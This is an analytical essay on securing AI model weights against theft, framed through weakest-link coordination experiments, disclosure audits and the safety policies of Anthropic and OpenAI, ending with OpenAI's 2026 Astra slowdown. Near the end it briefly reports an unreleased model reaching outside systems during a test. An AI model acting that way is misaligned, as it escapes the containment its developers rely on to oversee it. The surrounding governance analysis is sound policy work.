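Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared several ways individual contributions can combine into a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets, so each member in effect has a veto, which it can exercise without anyone's consent by contributing little. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

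Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the same distinction to computer systems, using the example of a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Each builder will match the others' height until building higher would cost that builder more than it is worth. Any common height up to the lowest of these limits is stable. The builder who gets the least benefit for the cost therefore sets the greatest height the group can sustain, and the group can stay below that height if the builders expect little of each other.

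When the builders benefit equally but have different costs, the best height for the group depends on their average cost, while the height they can sustain depends on the highest cost. Varian concludes that adding people makes such a system less reliable, because each newcomer may have higher costs than anyone already there. If everyone's costs and benefits are identical, group size makes no difference in the theory.

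The weakest-link rule also has the advantage that nobody can rely on a neighbour's effort in place of their own. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this with players who moved in turn. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule.

Model theft differs slightly from the wall, because a thief can try every developer and might succeed at any of them. Suppose six developers hold similar models and a thief makes one independent attempt on each. Five developers each have a 95 percent chance of resisting, and the sixth has a 60 percent chance. The chance that all six resist is 0.95⁵ × 0.60, or about 46 percent, which leaves a 54 percent chance of at least one theft.

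| Chance of resisting an attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Five developers at 0.95, one at 0.60 | 54% |
| Five at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 43% |
| All six at 0.95 | 26% |

Improving security at the one weak developer reduces the chance of theft far more than improving it at the five strong ones. Even perfect security at the five would leave a 40 percent chance of theft. Improving the weak developer may also be cheaper, since the first layers of protection cost the least.

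The weak developer also reduces how much the others' security spending lowers the overall risk. If one careful developer alone goes from 0.95 to 0.99, the overall risk falls by about 2 percentage points while the weak developer stays at 0.60, but it would fall by about 3 points if the weak developer were at 0.95.

The assumption that a thief tries every developer is fairly realistic now that AI has made skilled attacks cheap. A thief who had time for only one attempt and knew which developer was weakest would succeed 40 percent of the time, however well the others protected themselves. The attempts also may not be independent, because developers share suppliers and software. If the same flaws tended to expose several developers at once, the overall chance of a theft would be closer to 40 percent than to 54, and the weakest developer would account for nearly all of it.

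The argument fails if the models are not similar. If one model is far ahead and the thief wants only that one, the leader's own protection matters most. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent, while improving the weak developer's security does nothing to prevent that theft. This isn't a best-shot case either, because the best defences in the industry don't protect the leader if they belong to another company. Whether the argument holds may also depend on the thief. A criminal gang might be happy with the second-best model from six months ago, whereas a state trying to catch up would want the best.

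### Students choosing a number from 1 to 7

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the classic experiment on weakest-link games, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). They put 14 to 16 undergraduates in a group and had each choose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking, for ten rounds. Each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every point of the lowest choice in the group, minus 10 cents for every point of her own choice. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the students learned the lowest choice and usually nothing else.

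Nobody in this game can profit at another's expense, and everyone does best if all choose 7. Even so, the lowest choice in all seven large groups was 1 from the fourth round on, though first choices had varied widely. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports that 72 percent of the students had dropped to 1 within the ten rounds.

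Some groups then played a version in which high effort cost nothing, and by the fifth round 96 percent of the students were choosing 7. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds, even though they clearly understood the game.

Pairs did much better. When the same two students played together throughout, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best outcome. When partners changed every round, choices drifted with no clear trend. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collects results from several such experiments as they stood in the fifth round:

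| Group size | Number of groups | Everyone chose 7 | At least one person chose 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

The Frontier Model Forum has six members, and six companies signed the White House Accord. In the laboratory, no group of six had a lowest choice above 3 by the fifth round. Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six.

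Group size matters mostly because the probabilities multiply. Suppose a student expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 has a higher expected payoff than choosing 1 if the chance that *all* the others choose 7 is above 50 percent. In a pair, she needs to be just over 50 percent confident in her partner. In a group of six, she needs about 87 percent confidence in each of the other five, and in a group of sixteen, about 95 percent in each of the other fifteen. Similarly, a developer could trust each rival fairly well and still expect at least one to fall short.

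### Getting out of the trap

Later experiments found several ways to prevent or reverse the collapse. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004), groups of four played the employees of a firm whose output depended on its least hard-working employee. With a low bonus for joint effort, most groups fell to the lowest effort level. Raising the bonus led many to recover, and a large rise worked no better than a small one. Groups that had recovered mostly kept their effort up after the bonus fell again, unlike the much larger groups of students who had briefly played for free. Brandts and Cooper think the rise served mainly as a signal for everyone to increase their effort at the same time. Restarting the game without a rise did not have the same effect.

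The higher bonus also made it less risky to move up from the bottom. In a second study, *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) calculate that an employee needed to be 94 percent sure that each colleague would also move up before it was worth doing so under the low bonus, compared with 79 percent under the higher one.

That study also varied whether groups saw everyone's effort after each round or only the lowest. Groups that saw everyone's effort recovered better after the bonus rose, because some players usually increased their effort first and the others tended to follow when they could see this. In groups that saw only the lowest effort, the early movers had no sign that anyone had joined them and might give up. Seeing everyone's effort made no difference to whether groups that were already doing well continued to do so after a cut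 in the bonus.

Communication helps, though less in bigger groups. *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a survey of these experiments, reports that even a free and minimal message about what a player intends to do can quickly bring a group to the best outcome. But in an earlier experiment by Weber and three colleagues, a leader's short speech urging high effort worked in groups of two and failed in groups of ten.

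Growing a group slowly can also keep its minimum high. Weber started with two players, let them settle at a high level, and then added others, almost always one at a time, until there were twelve. In nine groups, newcomers had seen all the earlier results. Five of those nine kept a lowest choice of 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size, and three of the five held at 7. In three other groups, newcomers had not seen the earlier results, and all three had fallen to 1 by the time they reached eight players. All five groups that started with twelve players also fell to 1. In a related experiment, Weber had four participants act as managers who decided how fast to grow their groups. All four went too fast at first, and only the two who started again more slowly succeeded.

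### From students to companies

Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. They argue that most of what prevents it, such as talking and observing each other, is common in real life. AI developers can certainly talk, and they make decisions in teams. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) found in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* that teams coordinate better than individuals.

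But developers know less about each other than the students did. The students learned the lowest choice after every round, even in the experiments that gave them the least information. A developer can't observe its rivals' security, so it doesn't know which rival is the least protected or how weak that rival's security is. Developers also don't know each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg's *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* shows that when costs are private, even the best equilibrium of a weakest-link game is inefficient.

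The stakes also differ. A student in the 1990 experiment could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session. That was enough to make students take the game seriously, but their choices are weak evidence of how executives behave with billions at risk.

Two other differences between the laboratory and the industry matter more. In the laboratory, all effort above the group's lowest is wasted, but a developer that guards its weights better than its rivals still protects its own investment, so its security is unlikely to fall to the lowest possible level. The other difference, competition, pushes security down. No student earned more because another chose badly, whereas a developer can gain ground on a rival that slows itself down with security measures. A careless developer may therefore have a reason to stay careless that no student had, and the signals and growth schemes that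 helped student groups may not be enough.

The experiments show fairly convincingly that a group can settle at a low level even when nobody wants it to, and that larger groups are more likely to do so. They can't show what level AI developers would settle at.

### Raising a low minimum in steps

A low minimum need not stay low. Nikolov (2015), in *One Step at a Time*, registered an experiment with 256 participants at Renmin University of China on whether groups do better if they start small. In each round, players could contribute a fixed amount or nothing, and they earned a return only if everyone in their group contributed. Some groups faced a high amount from the start, some had six rounds at a low amount before a sudden jump, and some moved up to the high amount in small steps. In the last round, when every group faced the high amount, 61 percent of the groups that had moved up gradually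 succeeded, compared with 33 percent of those that had jumped suddenly and 17 percent of those that had started high.

Developers could apply this by agreeing first on a few SL2 measures and adding others every few months. The jump from the SL2 list to the whole SL3 list might be too large for one step. The experimenters set the amounts for the students, but developers would have to agree on each increase, and the least willing could refuse every time. It would help to agree on the whole schedule at the start, while the expensive steps are still years away.

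A developer could also lead by example. Varian shows that if players in a weakest-link game move in turn and can see earlier moves, the group reaches the highest level that its least willing member will match. The first player can safely go that high because the others will follow. This only works if the others can see the move, so a developer that improves its security in private gives up most of its influence.

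### Small clubs and wide membership

A smaller group can agree on a higher minimum, because the least willing developers are not in it and each member has fewer others to worry about. The group may also attract new members later. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) studied a game in which larger groups could earn more and players could leave or merge groups. Small groups that had established full effort and mutual trust grew into large, successful ones in most of the communities they studied, and initially doubtful players eventually conformed. Weber's results suggest that newcomers need to see a record of success before they join, so a group of developers that kept all its audit results private would have little to show them.

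A club helps more with reaching agreement than with preventing theft. In the six-developer example, suppose three of the careful developers form a club and raise their chance of resisting theft to 0.99. The chance of at least one theft falls from 54 to 47 percent. Now suppose all six instead agree on a minimum of only 0.80. Five already exceed it, so only the sixth has to improve, from 0.60, and the chance of at least one theft falls from 54 to 38 percent. The wider, less demanding agreement reduces the risk more than the strict club does, as long as the weakest developer joins and complies.

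The comparison reverses if the club's models are far better than everyone else's, because a thief who wants the best model then has to get past the club's defences. In 2025 Brundage judged that the closest competitors were only months apart, which favours wide membership, at least against thieves who don't need the latest model. The two approaches could also be combined, with all the developers accepting a modest minimum and those with the strongest models promising each other a higher one.

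## Audits of what companies disclose about weight security

Outsiders can read what developers publish about their security, but they can't inspect the defences themselves to see who already meets a modest minimum. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments on how well their own documents showed they had kept them. Protecting model weights scored lowest of the eight commitments, averaging 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

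### Three questions about weights

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which meant 480 judgements across the 16 companies. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as policies, technical reports and blog posts, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored every company, and all four discussed the disagreements between the two.

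The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 75.6 percent. The average indicator was awarded to about half the companies, so two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time. That makes the result less impressive than it sounds when Wang and colleagues call it substantial agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the promises.

Three indicators concern weights:

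1. Does the company have security controls specifically for its model weights? General good practice in cloud security doesn't count.
2. Does it run a programme to detect insider threats that covers its models or AI services?
3. Does it limit access to the weights to staff whose jobs require it? Limits on access to data or code don't count.

Five companies earned points for what they disclosed:

| Company | Controls for weights | Insider programme | Limited access | Score |
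|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 66.7% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33.3% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33.3% |

OpenAI, for example, had described secure research environments and a service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic was the only company to disclose an insider-risk programme. It missed the third point because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

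Some of the zero scores were also borderline. Inflection wrote that it restricted access to data and code but did not mention weights. Meta said it intended to set up insider threat detection but gave no evidence that it had. Salesforce offers its customers help against insider threats but did not clearly say that it uses such a programme to protect its own AI systems.

METR's count of 11 developers whose policies address weight security is consistent with these results, because a company can have a policy without showing that it has acted on it. Wang and colleagues criticize companies for often describing their compliance in very general terms. They quote one statement about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models" that came with no proof.

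### 17 percent or 23 percent

The version Wang and colleagues published in October 2025 gives the average score for weight security as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section. The difference comes from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software and AI tools. The text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, but the detailed tables in the longer version give it all three points by default because it isn't a frontier developer.

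The five companies in the table earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 16.7 percent. Adding Palantir's three default points brings the total to 11, or 22.9 percent. The lower figure is better to quote because it matches the list of eleven zeros and includes only points that companies earned by disclosing something.

Neither figure is a good measure of frontier developers in particular. Several signatories had few weights worth stealing, and Wang and colleagues doubt that the promise made sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum earned 8 of their 18 possible points, or 44 percent. That is poor for a promise they had made to the White House, but well above 17 percent.

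Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model at the end of 2024. For Meta, this was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could already download, although the promise covers only unreleased weights. Meta still had a duty to guard its models before release, and it had published no evidence of doing so.

### Forum members and the rest

Across all eight promises, Forum members averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Members earned all eight points for weight security, and the other companies earned none. These scores do not by themselves show that joining the Forum makes companies keep their promises.

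Part of the gap comes from the scoring itself. One of the 30 indicators is sharing information with other companies, and another is belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Wang and colleagues gave members both points because they were members. Leaving out these two indicators narrows the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30. (Removing Palantir's default points would widen it again by one.)

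The Forum also requires companies to publish guidelines for managing risks before they join, so every member has something to disclose by then. Members face more public scrutiny than a company like Adobe, whose main business is not frontier AI.

Companies that signed the commitments early also scored higher. The first seven averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent. But six of the first seven are Forum members, so it is hard to separate the effect of signing early from that of Forum membership. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 36.7 percent, which suggests that signing early was not enough for a high score, though this is evidence from only one company.

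The Forum may have had some effect on disclosure. Wang and colleagues note that it has published technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. But they scored each company only once, so their data can't show whether any company disclosed more after joining. Scoring Amazon's and Meta's documents from before and after they joined in May 2024 would be a better test. Meta's score of zero on weight security, seven months after it joined, is discouraging.

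### What silence means

A zero in this study means that the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have excellent security. Under the White House text, companies promised to protect their weights but did not promise to publish how. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may stay quiet about its insider-threat programme for security reasons, and that full disclosure could weaken the defences it describes.

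They reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without harming their security. This is convincing for basic facts. An employee considering copying the weights would learn very little from hearing that the company monitors for insider threats, and might be deterred. The reply is weaker for details, and even for basic facts it rests on few examples. Four companies met the first indicator, only Anthropic met the second, and three met the third.

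The reply also affects how to interpret the zeros. If disclosure has almost no downside, a company with good security has little reason to stay silent, so silence starts to look suspicious. The reply fails if disclosure is risky, but companies then have a legitimate reason not to disclose.

If half of all developers have an insider-threat programme but only one in five of those discloses it, a developer that says nothing still has a 44 percent chance of having one. Outsiders therefore learn almost nothing from its silence. If four in five disclosed it, the chance would fall to 17 percent. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

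Secrecy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because companies apparently also fail to do things, or to write them down, when they have no security reason for silence. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their AI systems, a scheme that only works if people know about it. The average score for this promise was 34.4 percent, the second lowest of the eight promises, and eight companies scored zero.

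Higher scores on weight security would provide only limited assurance, because the indicators measure whether a safeguard exists, not how strong it is. A developer at SL2 and one at SL4 could both earn two points by publishing similar paragraphs. Such disclosures could hardly give a developer the 75 percent confidence in its rival that it needed in the worked example of an assurance game, especially since the rival chooses what to publish.

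Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report on their progress, for instance six months after signing. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments next to what it has done about it. Other companies could easily do the same, which would make broken promises easier to spot, though readers would still have to take each company's word for what it had done.

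### A newer index without a score for weights

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is much more recent than the 2024 scores and covers several important developers that never signed the 2023 commitments, including xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public material and from a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

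Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. No other company got more than a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed.

None of the index's 37 indicators is about protecting weights from theft. The closest ones cover related matters, such as rewards for finding flaws in a company's systems and whether further training can remove a model's safeguards. A reviewer might consider weight security when grading a company's safety framework, but readers couldn't tell from the published grade. Anthropic's first place is therefore not evidence that its weights are the best protected. FAR.AI's leaderboard has "security" in its name, but it covers safeguards against misuse, not protection of weights.

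The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approach in the United States and the European Union, so some of the 2024 scores may have changed. Meta might now earn a point or two on weight security if it were scored again. The Future of Life Institute adds that these frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, so a better score could still rest on the company's own account.

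The institute repeats its index about twice a year and kept 35 of its indicators from the previous edition. Adding the three questions that Wang and colleagues asked about weights would take little work. Readers could then see whether disclosure was improving and, for the first time, compare the White House signatories with xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers.

### An insider's estimate

People who work with the companies' security teams know things that the documents leave out. In her 30 May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while some others were at "a much lower security point". She said that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly.

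Thiergart is well placed to make such an estimate because she co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which then had around 40 people from across the industry. But she named no companies and did not explain how she reached the estimate. The Task Force also exists to promote stronger security, which may incline her to stress how far developers still have to go. As one informed person's impression, the estimate deserves more weight than a guess but much less than an audit.

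Her estimate is hard to check against the disclosures. SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so a developer close to reaching it should have a working insider-threat programme. Five months before her talk, only Anthropic had disclosed one. Other companies may have had programmes they did not disclose, or may not have started on that part of SL3. Fewer of them may also have been close to SL3 than she believed.

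Thiergart gave Google as an example of how a good reputation can mislead. Most people regard it as a leader in security, she said, yet one of its engineers had taken more than 500 documents about chip design. The documents were not model weights, and Google has more to guard than most companies. But if Google's defences could fail to prevent this, a company's published description of its defences is weak evidence that they work.

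The estimate is also a year and a half old. Developers have had time to improve their security, but attackers now have far more capable AI models, so a developer that has changed nothing may have dropped a security level.

If Thiergart was right about mid-2025, most frontier developers would have needed almost no extra work to meet a shared minimum of SL2. Only the few she placed much lower would have needed substantial work, and those are the ones a thief would try first. A minimum of SL3 would have required work from nearly every developer, so it would have been harder to negotiate. Thiergart didn't say which developers were behind, and they can't be identified from the 2024 scores or the 2026 index. Companies drawing up a minimum today could not tell from public evidence whether the weakest developer was among them.

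## How developers' own policies respond to rivals with weaker security

Many frontier developers have published safety policies that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would protect such a model. Revisions to these policies show what happened to promises when keeping them was about to become expensive or when rivals might promise less. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023.

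### Eight days before the standard took effect

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. One of these, ASL-3, combines protection of the weights with filters that keep a model from helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic first applied it on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the security half of the standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Until then, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

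For weapons risks, Anthropic was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which it thought was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk.

The first reason is somewhat convincing, since an attacker with a jailbreak that works on everything doesn't need to break in. The second is less convincing, because one capable employee is enough to steal the weights. If that employee published them, many people would have a model without safeguards, which is the danger Anthropic described.

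The change and its date are on record, but it is only an inference that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the older standard in time. The timing fits that explanation, though a company about to apply a standard for the first time would also have an innocent reason to review its requirements closely. Anthropic did not mention cost or competitors in the changelog.

In an earlier revision, in October 2024, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to protect models at ASL-2, the level below ASL-3, against distillation and large-scale attacks, saying those models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. It also replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of the result they should achieve. This gave its engineers more freedom but made it harder for outsiders to check whether the company had met its commitments.

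### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026. By its account, its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if its rivals don't.

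Anthropic said it relaxed its promise because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet, so the change was a response to what rivals might do.

Another reason may have been that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, notes. The summary cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. This obstacle would remain even if every rival had excellent security.

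GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, confirms that some of the new recommendations used to be commitments. This is the clearest documented weakening in any of these policies. The July 2026 version, the ninth, shows how far the two columns now differ:

- **Models that help amateurs make known weapons.** Anthropic will keep ASL-3 protections or better. It recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft, and expects to meet that standard itself.
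- **Models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons.** Anthropic recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4. Its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats.
- **Models that can automate AI research.** Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4, along with controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive. Its own plan includes "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and detailed logs of AI development that AI systems search for threats.

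Anthropic thinks every developer of the two more dangerous kinds of model should be able to stop most state operations, but it does not promise to reach that level unilaterally.

The SL4 recommendation also depends on who the likely attackers are. Anthropic would set the level by the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights. An agreement that included rival states could therefore make adequate security cheaper, a benefit missing from most arguments for a shared minimum.

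Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a published roadmap of security goals, which it says are "not hard commitments", and it grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs, describe how the comparison affected the decision, and list what it did to encourage regulation. Anthropic could still go ahead, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

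### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic made three further commitments that depend on its competitors. Two apply only to models it calls "highly capable", which roughly means models that could do the work of its whole research staff or have dramatically sped up AI progress.

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
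2. **Every close competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
3. **A competitor has found something better.** If a rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

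Together, these commitments leave out what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments do not cover, and it revised the policy in April 2026 partly to make this clear. A promise to consider a pause is much weaker than a commitment to halt development until safeguards are ready, which METR lists as a common element of company policies.

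### OpenAI's permission to do less

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own requirements for a kind of danger if another developer builds or releases a model that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

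These restrictions would stop a developer from starting a race in which each undercuts the other, because it would have to stay more protective than its careless rival. But a small margin would satisfy that requirement. If OpenAI's protection stood at 10 on some scale and a rival's at 4, the clause would allow OpenAI to drop to 5. The risk test might not prevent this drop. If criminals could easily steal the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that the theft of its own similar model would add little harm.

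It is unclear whether the clause applies to weight security. The clause covers "safeguards", which OpenAI treats in some passages as separate from security controls but defines in the next section as "safety and security controls". A company that wanted to relax its weight security could rely on the wider meaning.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of the clause mentions only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. The difference matters for theft because a thief can steal an unreleased model.

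Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce that a rival's weak safeguards influenced such an assessment. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any reduction under the clause itself.

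OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not commit the company to any of RAND's security levels. For models it rates "High", OpenAI requires practices such as layered defences, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and regular outside audits. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that nobody can judge a level of security from principles like these. That seems right, because two companies could follow the whole list and still differ widely in which attackers they could stop.

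In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework is more specific about model weights. OpenAI encrypts them in storage and in transit, and access requires approval from more than one person. The framework gives no graded security level either, but it has no clause that lets OpenAI do less on security when a rival does less.

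### The two policies side by side

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Required level | ASL-3 or better; roughly SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry | A list of practices for "High" models; a halt for "Critical" ones until OpenAI has set a standard |
| Attackers excluded | Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders, and states using purpose-built methods against one target | None named |
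| Condition tied to rivals | Will do more if it is ahead or all close rivals are careful | May do less if a rival is careless |
| If rivals' security is unknown | No duty to go beyond its own plans | No permission under the clause to do less |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and a trust if the comparison with rivals plays a major role | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |

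At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive would be held responsible for a delay and also judges whether rivals are careful enough to justify one. A chief executive who wanted to use rivals' carelessness as a reason not to delay would have to persuade more people at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group can only advise and leaders can decide without it.

Google DeepMind's position is less definite. A company could use Google DeepMind's argument about collective action either to press others to improve their security or to excuse doing less itself. The argument also sets no threshold for how weak a rival's security would have to be before Google DeepMind changed its own plans.

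Meta and xAI have also published frameworks, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI promised one at the Seoul summit. An outsider can't tell just from the existence of such a policy how the company would respond to a rival with weak security. They would also need to know what evidence about the rival the company would consider and whether it would raise or lower the company's own obligations.

### An invitation to wait, or an honest promise?

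A critic could say that conditional promises encourage every developer to wait for the least careful one. If each developer will strengthen its security only after all the others have, nobody has to start. A defender could respond that a conditional promise is the honest kind. In an assurance game, complying is a developer's better choice only if it is confident enough that its rivals will comply too, so a developer that promises to comply regardless may be promising something it would not do.

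Anthropic's second commitment fits the assurance game closely. Anthropic would match careful rivals, even if that meant delay, but only if it had strong evidence about *all* of them. Suppose five competitors have comparable models, all are careful, and Anthropic has a 90 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If these chances are independent, Anthropic has a 59 percent chance of getting strong evidence about all five, compared with 81 percent if there are only two competitors. The commitment is therefore most likely to take effect while very few companies have the most capable models.

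If two developers made the same commitment and each lacked evidence about the other, both would stay at their current level of security, even if both were willing to raise it together. Anthropic's first commitment could break this deadlock because it obliges the leader to go first. But it requires a clear lead, and a company only a few months ahead may well conclude that its lead is not significant.

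OpenAI's clause works the other way round from Anthropic's commitments, which matters for weight security because outsiders can hardly ever confirm how well a developer guards its weights. Without that confirmation, Anthropic's stricter standard stays out of force, whereas OpenAI's existing standard stays in force because OpenAI cannot rigorously confirm that a rival's security is worse. OpenAI's clause is the better design for a shared minimum on this point, because a developer should have to prove that its rivals are careless before it weakens its security, rather than prove that they are careful before it strengthens it. The clause's weakness is that the standard it protects is so loosely defined.

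Anthropic could reply that a vague unconditional promise is easy to keep, whereas its own policy states a level it may fail to reach. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. This candour helps rivals see that demonstrating good security might change Anthropic's behaviour. But Anthropic benefits commercially if it concludes that the evidence falls short, so rivals also have reason to doubt that any demonstration would be enough.

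The record so far slightly favors the critics over the defenders. Anthropic gave up unconditional commitments, citing what rivals might do. No developer appears to have announced that it strengthened security for its model weights because a rival had proved that the rival's own security was strong. This could be because the promises are insincere or because nobody has yet offered such proof.

### Stricter security without waiting

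Developers have sometimes accepted delays and restrictions that their rivals had not agreed to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, adds that the company paused certain internal work and applied security controls it had never needed before. He describes this as the first time an AI company had publicly slowed a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

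Eleven days later, OpenAI went further after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That figure is twice the 10 percent slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought could put a company at a disadvantage, though extra computing and slower research are different measures.

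It is less clear that OpenAI did everything it had promised. Under the 2025 framework, it should "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. The August reports describe only a slowdown and a pause of some activities. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, which it did on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). But it had written in its governance framework that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out.

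OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, but it was still preparing the new version in mid-August. On 28 September, it published early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. The company therefore made real sacrifices while its written rules lagged behind its models.

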